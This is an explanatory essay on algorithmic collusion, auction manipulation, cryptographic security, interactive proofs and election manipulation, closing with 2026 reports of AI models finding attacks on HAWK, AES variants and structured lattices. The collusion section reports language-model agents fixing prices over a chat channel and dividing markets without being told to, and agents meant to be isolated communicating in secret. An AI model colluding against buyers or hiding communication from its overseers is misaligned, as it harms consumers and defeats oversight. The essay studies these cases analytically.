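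High prices alone don't prove that sellers are threatening to punish each other. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that they can also arise when sellers fit a wrong model of demand and set the prices that are optimal under it. It also cites a 2025 result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, the other optimises against it, and prices rise. Buyers pay too much in both cases, but a regulator who looks for punishment strategies would miss them.

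The review of earlier work in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites field evidence that German petrol stations with a single local rival earned higher margins once both stations used pricing software, but not when only one did. Another study in that review found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others.

Different auction formats are vulnerable to different kinds of collusion. Suppose Ines values an item at 10, Ruth values it at 6, and Ruth has agreed to let Ines win. In a second-price auction Ines still bids 10, so Ruth would have to pay 10 to break the agreement. In a first-price auction Ines has to bid low to profit from the deal, perhaps 1, and Ruth can take the item for 1.01. A deliberate ring is therefore more stable under the second-price rule. For bidders that only learn from results, collusion is more of a concern under the first-price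 rule, because a low bid earns more than an honest one whenever rivals also bid low. Garra notes that in 2022 Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found collusion among Q-learning bidders in first-price auctions, and that Fish and colleagues extended their own results to that format. But collusion is not automatic. Shah and colleagues' GPT-5-mini bidders bid close to what theory predicts even against copies of themselves.

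Models that can talk to each other may agree to collude. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated market in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to fix prices, though they were told only to maximise profit. Removing the channel does not always prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided up markets without any direct communication. A designer may also be wrong about whether a channel exists. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating with one another.

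### Checks and repairs

An auditor can test a claim of strategy-proofness by changing one past bid and recomputing the result, but this detects none of the manipulations described here. She should also change two bids at once, and split one bidder's report between two names. It is also useful to add a bidder and see whether revenue falls. Suppose X bids 10 for two parking spaces together and Y bids 9 for one. X wins and pays 9. If Z then joins with a bid of 9 for one space, Y and Z win and pay 1 each, so the seller's revenue drops from 9 to 2. Real competition should not reduce revenue this way, and someone with a spare identity could cause the drop.

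Verifying identities makes false names harder to use, but it gives up anonymity and excludes people without the right papers. It also helps only if the rules use the information. In the broadcast auction, the owners were known, but the rules treated their stations separately. Doraszelski and colleagues simulated a rule that stops owners of several stations from withdrawing only those unlikely to earn much in the auction. In the simulations, the rule removed between 71 and 89 per cent of the extra payouts. Identity checks would still not stop separate people from colluding, or detect programs that act for different owners but make decisions in similar ways.

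When participants can easily create extra identities, a rule can still ensure that using them brings no advantage. At a fixed price of 4 per parking space, X pays 8 for both spaces however many names it uses, and Y and Z, who each value a space at 2, cannot gain by lying together. Yokoo and colleagues proved that any such rule must sometimes allocate inefficiently. Here, a price of 4 leaves both spaces empty when only Y and Z turn up. If the price is so low that the operator has to draw lots, extra names become useful again.

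An operator can resist bribery by requiring deposits and limiting what any single vote decides. Whether these measures are enough depends on how much money an attacker can credibly put at risk, not on how much he would end up spending, which may be zero. Large deposits exclude poorer participants, and a low limit on stakes prevents people from using the mechanism for the questions they most need it to settle.

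Instructions are a weak remedy for collusion between programs. In Garra's experiments, a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging the agents for expected damages brought prices close to that level, and adding an active extra seller had the strongest effect. However, charging damages requires an enforcer who can estimate the competitive price, and somebody has to pay for the extra seller.

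A public transcript guards against a dishonest operator, because the seller can't invent bids if everyone announces theirs openly and at the same time. Publishing only the final price is not enough, because each loser may believe that somebody else set it. But openness also helps participants collude. Akbarpour and Li mention that keeping the winner's name secret gives ring members a chance to cheat on one another, and in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices fell when one seller could see less of its rival's history. A seller could instead publish the bids in encrypted form and prove that she applied the auction rule to them. This hides the bids from the ring but makes the guarantee depend on the cryptography.

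## What cryptography guarantees against unlimited and limited computation

If a seller publishes encrypted bids and a proof that she applied the auction rule to them, bidders have to trust the cryptography instead of her. Cryptographic guarantees come in two strengths. Information-theoretic security holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Computational security holds against every strategy that a machine with limited computing power can run, including strategies nobody has thought of yet. Predicting people well or planning far ahead does not help an attacker against either. The attacker needs a faster algorithm for some mathematical problem, which helps only against computational security, or has to break another condition, for example by stealing a key.

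### Secrets that no amount of computing reveals

Ines wants to send Tom her bid for the parking space, a whole number from 0 to 99, without Ruth learning it. Ines and Tom have already agreed in private on a random key from the same range, 57. Ines adds the key to her bid of 10 and sends 67 (if the sum passes 99, she drops the hundred). Tom subtracts 57 to recover the bid. Ruth intercepts the 67 and can try all hundred keys, but each gives a different bid. For example, 57 gives 10 and 37 gives 30. Since all the keys are equally likely, she knows no more about the bid than before.

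This is the one-time pad. Claude Shannon, who set out the theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), called the property perfect secrecy. For a message $M$ and its encrypted form $C$,

$$\Pr[M=m\mid C=c]=\Pr[M=m]\qquad\text{for every } m \text{ and } c.$$

The equation doesn't depend on time or computing power, so a faster computer makes no difference. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) gives Shannon's exact condition for systems with equally many keys, messages and encrypted forms. Every key must be equally likely, and exactly one key must turn each message into each encrypted form. The method need not be secret. Designers should assume the enemy knows everything except the key, a rule that Reyzin's *Information-Theoretic Encryption* traces to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

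Perfect secrecy requires a key as long as the message, and the key can be used only once. With only 50 possible keys, 67 could stand for at most 50 bids, and Ruth could rule out the others. If Ines raises her bid to 14 and sends 71 under the same key, Ruth learns that the bid rose by 4. Perfect secrecy doesn't prevent tampering. Ruth can change 67 to 72 on the way, and Tom will read a bid of 15, even though Ruth doesn't know what either number means.

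### Computing together without an operator

Adi Shamir's secret sharing splits a secret among several people. To protect a number $s$ from any $t$ of them who pool what they hold, its owner picks random numbers $a_1,\dots,a_t$ and forms

$$f(x)=s+a_1x+\dots+a_tx^t,$$

doing all arithmetic modulo a prime (keeping only the remainder after dividing by it). Person $i$ receives $f(i)$. Any $t+1$ people can work out the polynomial, and so $f(0)=s$. For $t$ people, every possible secret fits exactly one polynomial, so they learn nothing.

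The three colleagues can use this to find their average ideal temperature without showing anyone their numbers. With $t=1$ and the prime 101, each person hides their ideal temperature in a line with a random slope and hands out points on that line.

| | Ines receives | Tom receives | Ruth receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's 18, slope 5 | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| Tom's 21, slope 40 | 61 | 0 | 40 |
| Ruth's 23, slope 90 | 12 | 1 | 91 |
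| Sum | 96 | 29 | 63 |

Tom sees 28 from Ines, which fits an ideal of 20 and a slope of 4 as well as it fits her real ones. Everyone then announces the sum of their own column. The three sums also lie on a line, whose value at zero is 2 × 96 − 29 = 163, or 62 modulo 101. The average is therefore 20.7 degrees. Each person learns only what the total and their own ideal imply. Ines, for example, can work out that the other two ideals add up to 44. Ruth can still enter 25 instead of 23, because the protocol replaces the operator but doesn't change the incentives of the averaging rule.

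Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988) showed in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* that $n$ parties can compute any function, including the median rule and auctions, on secret-shared inputs. Multiplication is the hard step because multiplying two numbers shared with polynomials of degree $t$ gives a polynomial of degree $2t$, and it takes $2t+1$ parties to determine that polynomial before they can reduce its degree again. So if everyone follows the protocol, privacy holds as long as fewer than half of the parties pool what they see.

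If some participants also send false messages, the limit drops to fewer than a third. Suppose one of the three colleagues announces a false sum. Ines sees that the three points no longer lie on a line, but any two points define a line, so she can't tell whether Tom or Ruth lied. With a fourth, honest colleague, three of the four points lie on the true line, and no other line passes through three of them. Ben-Or et al. prove that for some functions no protocol can exceed either limit.

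Protocols that rely on computational assumptions can tolerate more dishonest participants. The method in Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Completeness Theorem for Protocols with Honest Majority* tolerates saboteurs as long as most participants are honest, but it needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Suppose just two people, Ines and Tom, want to know whether at least one of them is looking for another job. If Ines is, the answer is yes whatever Tom's situation, so she should learn nothing about him. They can do this with one-way functions, but every protocol without them leaks some extra information.

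The information-theoretic version also assumes a private channel between each pair of parties and messages that arrive on schedule. Above all, someone has to count the parties correctly. If two of the four participants are copies of Ruth's software, she exceeds the limit before the computation starts.

### Checking the work of a stronger machine

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who may have a great deal. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives two requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier. Statistical soundness means that, for every strategy a dishonest prover might use,

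$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false claim}]\le\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number and the probability comes from the verifier's own coin tosses. The prover may have unlimited computing power.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the simplest useful case in 1977. Ines pays a contractor with a data centre to multiply two $n\times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$, and the contractor returns a matrix $C$. She tosses a coin for each column to get a vector $r$ of zeros and ones, then checks whether $A(Br)=Cr$. For example, take

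$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The contractor has changed the 8 to a 9. If Ines draws $r=(0,1)$, then $A(Br)=(4,8)$ while $Cr=(4,9)$, so she catches the error. If she draws $(1,0)$, both sides are $(4,10)$ and she misses it. Of the four possible vectors, two expose the error.

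A false claim passes one round with probability at most ½. If $C$ is wrong, then $D=AB-C$ has a nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ is $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. Whatever the other entries of $r$ are, at most one of the two equally likely values of $r_j$ makes this entry zero. Running $k$ independent rounds cuts the probability of passing to at most $2^{-k}$ (Raskhodnikova 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). For 40 rounds, the bound is $2^{-40}$, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

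Each round takes three products of a matrix and a vector. For $n=10{,}000$, forty rounds need about 12 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion to redo the work by the ordinary method. Drawing the entries of $r$ from a larger range makes even one round very reliable. *Maverick* (2026), which concerns outsourced language-model computations, gives the error probability as at most one over the size of the range (a finite field). It also notes that if the contractor only had to multiply a matrix by a single vector, checking the result takes as much computation as producing it.

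The guarantee depends on the contractor not knowing $r$ when he commits to $C$. If he knew that Ines would draw $(1,0)$, he could put all his errors in the second column. Forty rounds don't help if he knows all forty vectors, because when $n$ is above 40 he can always solve for a nonzero $D$ that they all miss. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) describes an older method with fixed checksums, which misses infinitely many error patterns even in the $2\times2$ case. A dishonest contractor can choose one of those patterns, though accidental faults may seldom produce one. According to *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023), removing the randomness while staying faster than multiplication is a longstanding challenge. If Ines's coin tosses come from a software generator, her guarantee is computational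 rather than statistical, because it holds only if the contractor can't predict the generator's output.

Complexity theorists proved that interactive proofs work not only for matrices but for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. Most of this range requires several rounds of questions and answers. The result convinces only the person asking the questions because, as Thaler explains, a third party reading the transcript can't know whether the prover saw them in advance.

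### Security against a limited budget

Most systems can't afford keys as long as their messages, and a short key can't withstand unlimited computing because an attacker can try every possibility. Cryptographers therefore define security by a game against an adversary with a limited budget:

1. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length.
2. A referee draws a random key, tosses a coin, and encrypts one of the two.
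3. The adversary computes for as long as her budget allows and guesses which one it was.

The adversary's advantage is $\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac12\right|$. It is exactly zero under the one-time pad. Computational security requires the advantage to be negligible for every adversary whose running time grows only polynomially with the key length $\lambda$. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant $c$, it eventually falls below $1/\lambda^c$ as $\lambda$ grows. Stronger versions of the game also let the adversary see other messages encrypted or decrypted under the same key.

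This sort of guarantee withstands strategic skill much better than an equilibrium does because it holds "for every adversary." The definition allows the adversary any plan and restricts only how much she computes. The equilibrium prediction for the first-price auction, by contrast, failed when one bidder foresaw the other's bid.

Engineers state the budget as a security level. A level of 128 bits means that the best known attack takes about $2^{128}$ operations. A machine that tries a billion keys a second gets through all 40-bit keys in 18 minutes. For 128-bit keys, a billion such machines would need about ten trillion years. A participant with a thousand times more hardware than anyone expected gains only about ten bits, which a designer can allow for in advance. The gain from a new algorithm has no such limit. Stinson suggests defining computational security by the best algorithm for breaking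 a system, but in practice people know only the best one published so far.

### Reductions, and why hardness is an assumption

A security proof in this setting is usually a reduction, which shows how to turn any method of winning the game into a method of solving some problem that people believe to be hard.

The discrete logarithm problem shows how reductions work. A small example is to find the exponent for which a power of 2 leaves remainder 9 when divided by 11. The answer is 6, since $2^6=64$. Real systems use enormous numbers, or points on an elliptic curve in place of powers. Suppose Ruth has a program that solves only randomly chosen cases. She picks a random exponent, say 7, multiplies 9 by $2^7$ and gets 8 modulo 11. The program returns 3, since $2^3=8$. She subtracts 7 from 3 and gets $-4$, which is equivalent to 6 because the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps. A program that solves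 random cases can therefore be used to solve all of them, so no particular secret is safer than the rest. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) gives the same construction for a widely used elliptic curve.

A reduction can lose security. If it turns an attack into a solver that takes $2^{40}$ times as long, a problem with 128-bit security guarantees only 88 bits for the system. The blog's author reports exploiting such a gap in FrodoKEM, which had a reputation for caution. After an attacker sent $2^{40}$ encrypted messages to one public key, a large but currently feasible computation could decrypt one of them. That contradicted an official security claim, and FrodoKEM's designers revised the system.

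Nobody has proved the underlying problems hard. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. The evidence is that many capable people have tried to find fast algorithms and failed. That is good evidence about people like them, and weaker evidence about a participant who is much better at finding algorithms than they were. (AI systems have joined the search, and the next section deals with what they have found.)

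The problems also differ in how much structure an attacker can exploit. Factoring and discrete logarithms have a neat algebraic structure that Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would use to solve both quickly on a large quantum computer. The leading replacements use lattices, and their security rests on problems such as recovering unknowns from many linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. Estimates of lattice security have fallen over time. According to the cr.yp.to blog, a 2010 paper estimated that breaking 256-dimensional lattices would take about $2^{150}$ operations, but a long series of small improvements has since made that figure far too high. Two more papers claimed speedups in late 2025. The blog post was part of a campaign against a standard that would use lattice encryption alone, and each recent paper claims to reduce security by only a few bits. Still, encrypting with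 an elliptic-curve system and a lattice system together, as the post recommends, adds little overhead and means an attacker has to break both.

Hash functions give attackers less structure to exploit. A hash function scrambles an input of any length into a short fixed-length output, and its designers try to leave no algebraic pattern. If they succeed, finding an input that produces a given $n$-bit output takes about $2^n$ attempts, and finding two inputs that share an output takes about $2^{n/2}$. But these designs can fail, and researchers found such pairs for the once-standard MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017.

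Hashes are enough to run a sealed-bid auction without a trusted seller. Ines publishes the hash of her bid joined to a long random string, then reveals both after the deadline. Without the random string, Ruth could hash every plausible bid and compare the results with Ines's hash. An accomplice of the seller can still commit to several bids and reveal only the one that suits him, so bidders who fail to reveal a bid should lose a deposit.

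The damage a new algorithm does depends on how long each guarantee has to last. A sealed bid has to stay secret only until everyone opens theirs. Encrypted bids that should stay secret for twenty years are at risk from the day somebody records them, and whoever has a new algorithm may keep quiet about it. Only the information-theoretic methods remove that risk.

### Proofs and arguments

In cryptography, an argument is like an interactive proof but is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but the guarantee is that finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. Freivalds' check becomes an argument if Ines stops tossing coins and lets the contractor derive the forty vectors from a hash of $A$, $B$ and $C$. Anyone can then check the result at any time without talking to him, and changing one digit of $C$ changes all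 the vectors unpredictably.

But the contractor can now try one false $C$ after another in private until one passes. He needs about $2^{40}$ attempts, which would take 13 days at a million a second, or 18 minutes on a thousand machines running at that speed. When Ines tossed the coins herself, she would have seen every failed attempt and dismissed him after the first few. Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash is called the Fiat-Shamir transformation. It requires a far smaller error than $2^{-40}$; Thaler mentions $2^{-128}$ as a typical target in cryptography.

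Arguments have practical advantages over statistically sound proofs. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a single short message that shows that a statement is true and that the prover knows the facts behind it. A zero-knowledge version reveals nothing else. A seller could therefore show that she charged the second-highest bid without disclosing any losing bid.

Some SNARKs also require somebody to create secret random numbers and then destroy them, because anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. In the private digital currency Zcash, such a forger could create coins out of nothing, according to the community wiki ZecHub. Zcash's newer design needs no such secret, but in May 2026 researchers found a fault in it that could in theory have allowed forgery. An auditor who hears that a system "proves" its results should therefore ask whether the soundness is statistical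 or computational, which problem it relies on, and who generated any secret numbers.

### Hardness as a protection for elections

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that most voting rules are open to manipulation. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed protecting votes the way cryptographers protect messages, by making it too hard to compute which false vote would benefit the voter.

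Such a lie is easy to find under most familiar voting rules. Suppose the office chooses a wall colour by giving three points to each person's first choice, two to the second and one to the third. The other votes give green 10 points, blue 9 and white 5, and green wins ties. Tom prefers blue, then green, then white. If he votes honestly, blue and green get 12 points each, so green wins. Bartholdi and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding a better vote. Tom puts blue first, then fills each lower place with any colour that doesn't stop blue from winning. Green would win if he put it second, so he puts white there instead, and blue wins by 12 points to 11. With ten colours, he would need at most about a hundred checks, although there are 3,628,800 possible rankings.

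The procedure fails for a rule that chess federations use. The rule ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win, and breaks ties by the total score of the opponents each has beaten. Moving a favourite up can also help her rivals, because it may change the scores of the candidates they defeated. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete, even for someone who knows every other vote.

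They acknowledge that this hardness is only worst-case, which is Nisan and Ronen's objection, and that they would have preferred the dependable hardness that cryptographers look for. They also note that a voter can try every ranking when there are few candidates; five candidates have only 120 possible rankings.

Later work asked how often manipulation succeeds when all rankings are equally likely. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, let a random voter replace her ranking with a random one. They proved that this helps her with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. This says nothing about computing, since a voter with three candidates has only six rankings to try. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009) had meanwhile covered four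 or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike, and Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. With $n$ voters, $k$ candidates and a rule that differs from every unmanipulable one in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, the share of elections that someone can manipulate is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\,n^{67}\,k^{166}}.$$

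It is enough for her to shuffle four neighbouring candidates in her ranking at random, so the search needs no ingenuity.

For ten voters, four candidates and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about $10^{-221}$, far below the roughly $10^{-38}$ that cryptographers accept as safe. Mossel and Rácz say they did not try to find the best bound. But the bound falls only polynomially as elections grow, so no reasonable rule can make opportunities to manipulate exponentially rare, as a good cipher does with successful guesses. Studies of particular rules, which both papers cite, give more practical evidence that manipulation is usually easy.

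Some protection against manipulation may survive. Friedgut and colleagues observe that real votes are not uniformly random and that perhaps only a few voters can manipulate efficiently. Under plurality voting with $n$ voters, the share of elections that any single voter can manipulate at all shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

Cryptographers have two advantages that election designers lack. They can draw their problems at random from a range where nearly every case seems to be hard, and they can give the legitimate user a key that the attacker doesn't have. Election designers can't choose voters' preferences, and anyone who knows the other votes can test a false ranking by running the public rule on it. Under the points system, Tom could have found his profitable lie by hand. Under a rule that is hard to manipulate, the participant with the most computing power may be the only one who finds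 such a lie.

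## How cryptographic assumptions have fared against AI

The case for computational security is that capable people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms for certain problems. In 2026, AI systems began searching for them too. Their results range from an attack that anyone with a large server can run in an afternoon to findings that the US government has mentioned but not described.

### A signature scheme and a shortened cipher

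On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found by the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. It had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute.

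HAWK's keys describe a lattice, a regular grid of points, in hundreds of dimensions. The same grid has many descriptions. In two dimensions, for example, combining the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) reaches every whole-number point, and so does combining (5, 3) and (8, 5). Roughly speaking, the secret key is a tidy description and the public key is a scrambled one, and anyone who recovers a tidy description can forge the owner's signature. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make a tidy description easier to recover, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had one that an attacker could find until Mythos found it.

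HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers provided as a challenge. The expected number of operations needed to recover its key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports a running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK with larger keys remains impractical to attack. But restoring the intended security would require roughly doubling the key size, and efficiency was the main reason to want HAWK. Its designers withdrew it from the competition.

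The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly 100,000 dollars in model use. The person supervising it knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on organisation. One of the model's parallel workers judged the key idea infeasible, but a second pursued it until it worked. Anyone can check the result by running the published code to see whether it recovers a key.

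Cryptographer Matthew Green (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2026) considers the HAWK result very meaningful. He says it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

HAWK came with a proof that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve its lattice problem, and that proof is still valid. According to *Summary of the HAWK attack*, the mistake was in the estimate of how hard HAWK's particular lattice problems were. Claude wrote the summary, and Green posted it on A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering with a warning that it might contain errors. The designers had chosen a number system with extra structure because it made keys small and signing fast, but that structure also introduced the symmetry. SIKE, an earlier candidate, failed for a similar reason in 2022, when human researchers broke it in about an hour on a laptop.

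Mythos's second target was AES, the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share one key. AES-128 scrambles each block of text in ten rounds, and researchers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos improved the best attack on seven rounds. Attacks of this type fill a large table with fingerprints of possible states in the middle of the cipher, then guess part of the key and look for a match. One stage of the earlier attack tried 256 values and looked up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other savings the attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on the measure.

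The attack is still impractical. According to Green, it takes $2^{89}$ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ texts chosen by the attacker. At a billion texts a second, that would take more than a quadrillion years. The attack also does not work against the full ten rounds.

Nobody can run this attack, so checking it took longer than finding it. Mythos produced the idea within a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The supervising researcher contributed little beyond encouragement. At first the model did not work on the problem because it treated AES as impossible to improve on, and it made progress only after the researcher told it that models tend not to try. A model may therefore fail to break a cipher only because it gave up early.

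Anthropic has also reported preliminary attacks on shortened versions of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, and of Serpent, an older rival of AES.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Mythos's attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ operations | $2^{38}$ operations, under four hours on a server |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | $2^{105}$ chosen texts | as many texts, 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | $2^{98}$ pairs of texts, $2^{86}$ operations | under $2^{30}$ texts, under an hour on a desktop |
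| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over $2^{70}$ pairs of texts, $2^{90}$ decryptions | practical key recovery |

Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that anyone can use to measure this ability in a model. Designers who repeat the tests on each new model can see how fast their safety margins are shrinking. But they can test only the models they have access to, and Mythos Preview had not been released when it found these attacks.

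### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from an internal research version of Claude. One paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards NIST released in 2024 for key agreement and digital signatures.

Both standards use lattice cryptography, which is based on linear equations with small errors. In an unstructured scheme, each equation has its own random coefficients. A structured scheme derives most coefficients from a few others by a fixed pattern, which saves space and time but gives attackers something to exploit. In June, the cr.yp.to blog had drawn attention to a statement in the official security analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, that the best known attacks did not use this structure. Anthropic's algorithm does use it, and the company found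 no similar improvement against unstructured lattices.

The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Such an algorithm can still be useless at practical sizes. In a hypothetical case where the old attack on a lattice of dimension $n$ takes $2^{n/5}$ operations and the new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$, the old attack needs about $2^{205}$ operations at $n = 1024$, while the new one needs $2^{1000}$.

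| Dimension | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | $2^{205}$ | $2^{1000}$ |
| 16,384 | $2^{3277}$ | $2^{2744}$ |
| 1,048,576 | $2^{209{,}715}$ | $2^{8000}$ |

The new attack is faster only above a dimension of about 12,600, where both would take around $2^{2500}$ operations.

The real algorithm has the same weakness. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of more than 20 cryptographers formed that weekend, saw the results before publication. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against the standards' lowest security levels. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient but considers it an open question whether they could ever make it practical.

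Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Larger keys add less protection against a quasi-polynomial attack, which is one reason for concern. In the invented example, going from dimension 1,024 to 2,048 doubles the old attack's exponent but raises the new attack's only from 1,000 to 1,331.

As of 1 December, no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs. Anthropic also published them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The Lean check shows that the proofs establish certain formal statements, but only AI models had compared those statements with what the papers claim. Claims in this field sometimes fail. Oded Regev showed in 2002 that an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which concerns hidden symmetries of regular polygons, would also solve certain lattice problems. Other researchers refuted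 a later claim to have found such an algorithm.

In the days before publication, the blockchain entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title without adding a random string. He posted it on 29 November, and somebody had worked out the title by the next morning, according to the blogger thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Ruth could have discovered Ines's bid in the same way.

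### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the papers came out, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) issued a warning on a different matter, advising the owners of national security systems, such as intelligence networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) quotes the agency's reasons at length and highlights AI companies' disclosure of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA did not describe the discoveries or name the companies.

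On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies stated jointly that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. Both statements can be true. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, thinks they address different questions, because the NSA is also worried about messages that adversaries record now and decrypt later. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* treats the danger as more immediate. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did not know the details either, but for planning purposes it assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to attack at least one widely used public-key system, which would threaten a few valuable targets.

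Most public information about the discovery comes from unnamed sources and close reading of the advisory. The best-supported claim is that the discovery is not the lattice result. A US official told the Wall Street Journal this, in a report that appears in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also said the warning concerned other algorithms and that the agency still considered the post-quantum standards safe.

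HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* reports that NBC News cited one unnamed person who said OpenAI and Anthropic had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to develop a way to break two widely used elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519. The same person said RSA, the older system that depends on factoring, was unaffected. No official source has confirmed this.

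Valsorda reached a similar conclusion from the advisory. The advisory tells operators to look for algorithms missing from the NSA's approved lists, where the only elliptic curves are P-384 and P-521. It accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA where operators cannot yet switch. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware.

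The omission of P-256 is weaker evidence than it looks. The older of the two lists dates from 2015, so a discovery made in 2026 cannot be why the NSA left P-256 off it (Wang, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, 2026). Wang suspects that the agency already knew of an expensive attack and that AI has rediscovered it. That is speculation, and the NSA may just have wanted a larger safety margin. The agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). The advisory's timing is also ambiguous, because the NSA already had reason to press for faster migration. New US national security purchases have to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, as The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports.

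The sources disagree about RSA. Bellovin takes its continued approval as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Prince may know more than Bellovin, or he may have been giving simple advice to people who need to replace both systems eventually. By 4 December, nobody had published an attack on either.

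### From mathematical progress to broken ciphers

Buterin and the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake expect AI to seriously weaken cryptographic assumptions that depend on mathematical structure. The cryptographer Yehuda Lindell and others see no evidence that elliptic-curve cryptography is close to being broken.

Green's account of public-key cryptography supports the first view. A public-key system needs a one-way function that someone with a secret shortcut can reverse. Only a handful of known mathematical objects offer this, and Green thinks too few people have studied them to be certain that no good attacks remain. Designers of shared-key ciphers don't need a secret shortcut, so they can make the scrambling as messy as they like. The record so far is consistent with this account. HAWK was broken through its structure, while Mythos gained only a small factor against seven rounds of AES.

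The published AI successes have all been either impractical or against targets that were new, small or deliberately weakened. People have studied factoring for about 350 years, and elliptic curves have had far more scrutiny than HAWK. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or not.

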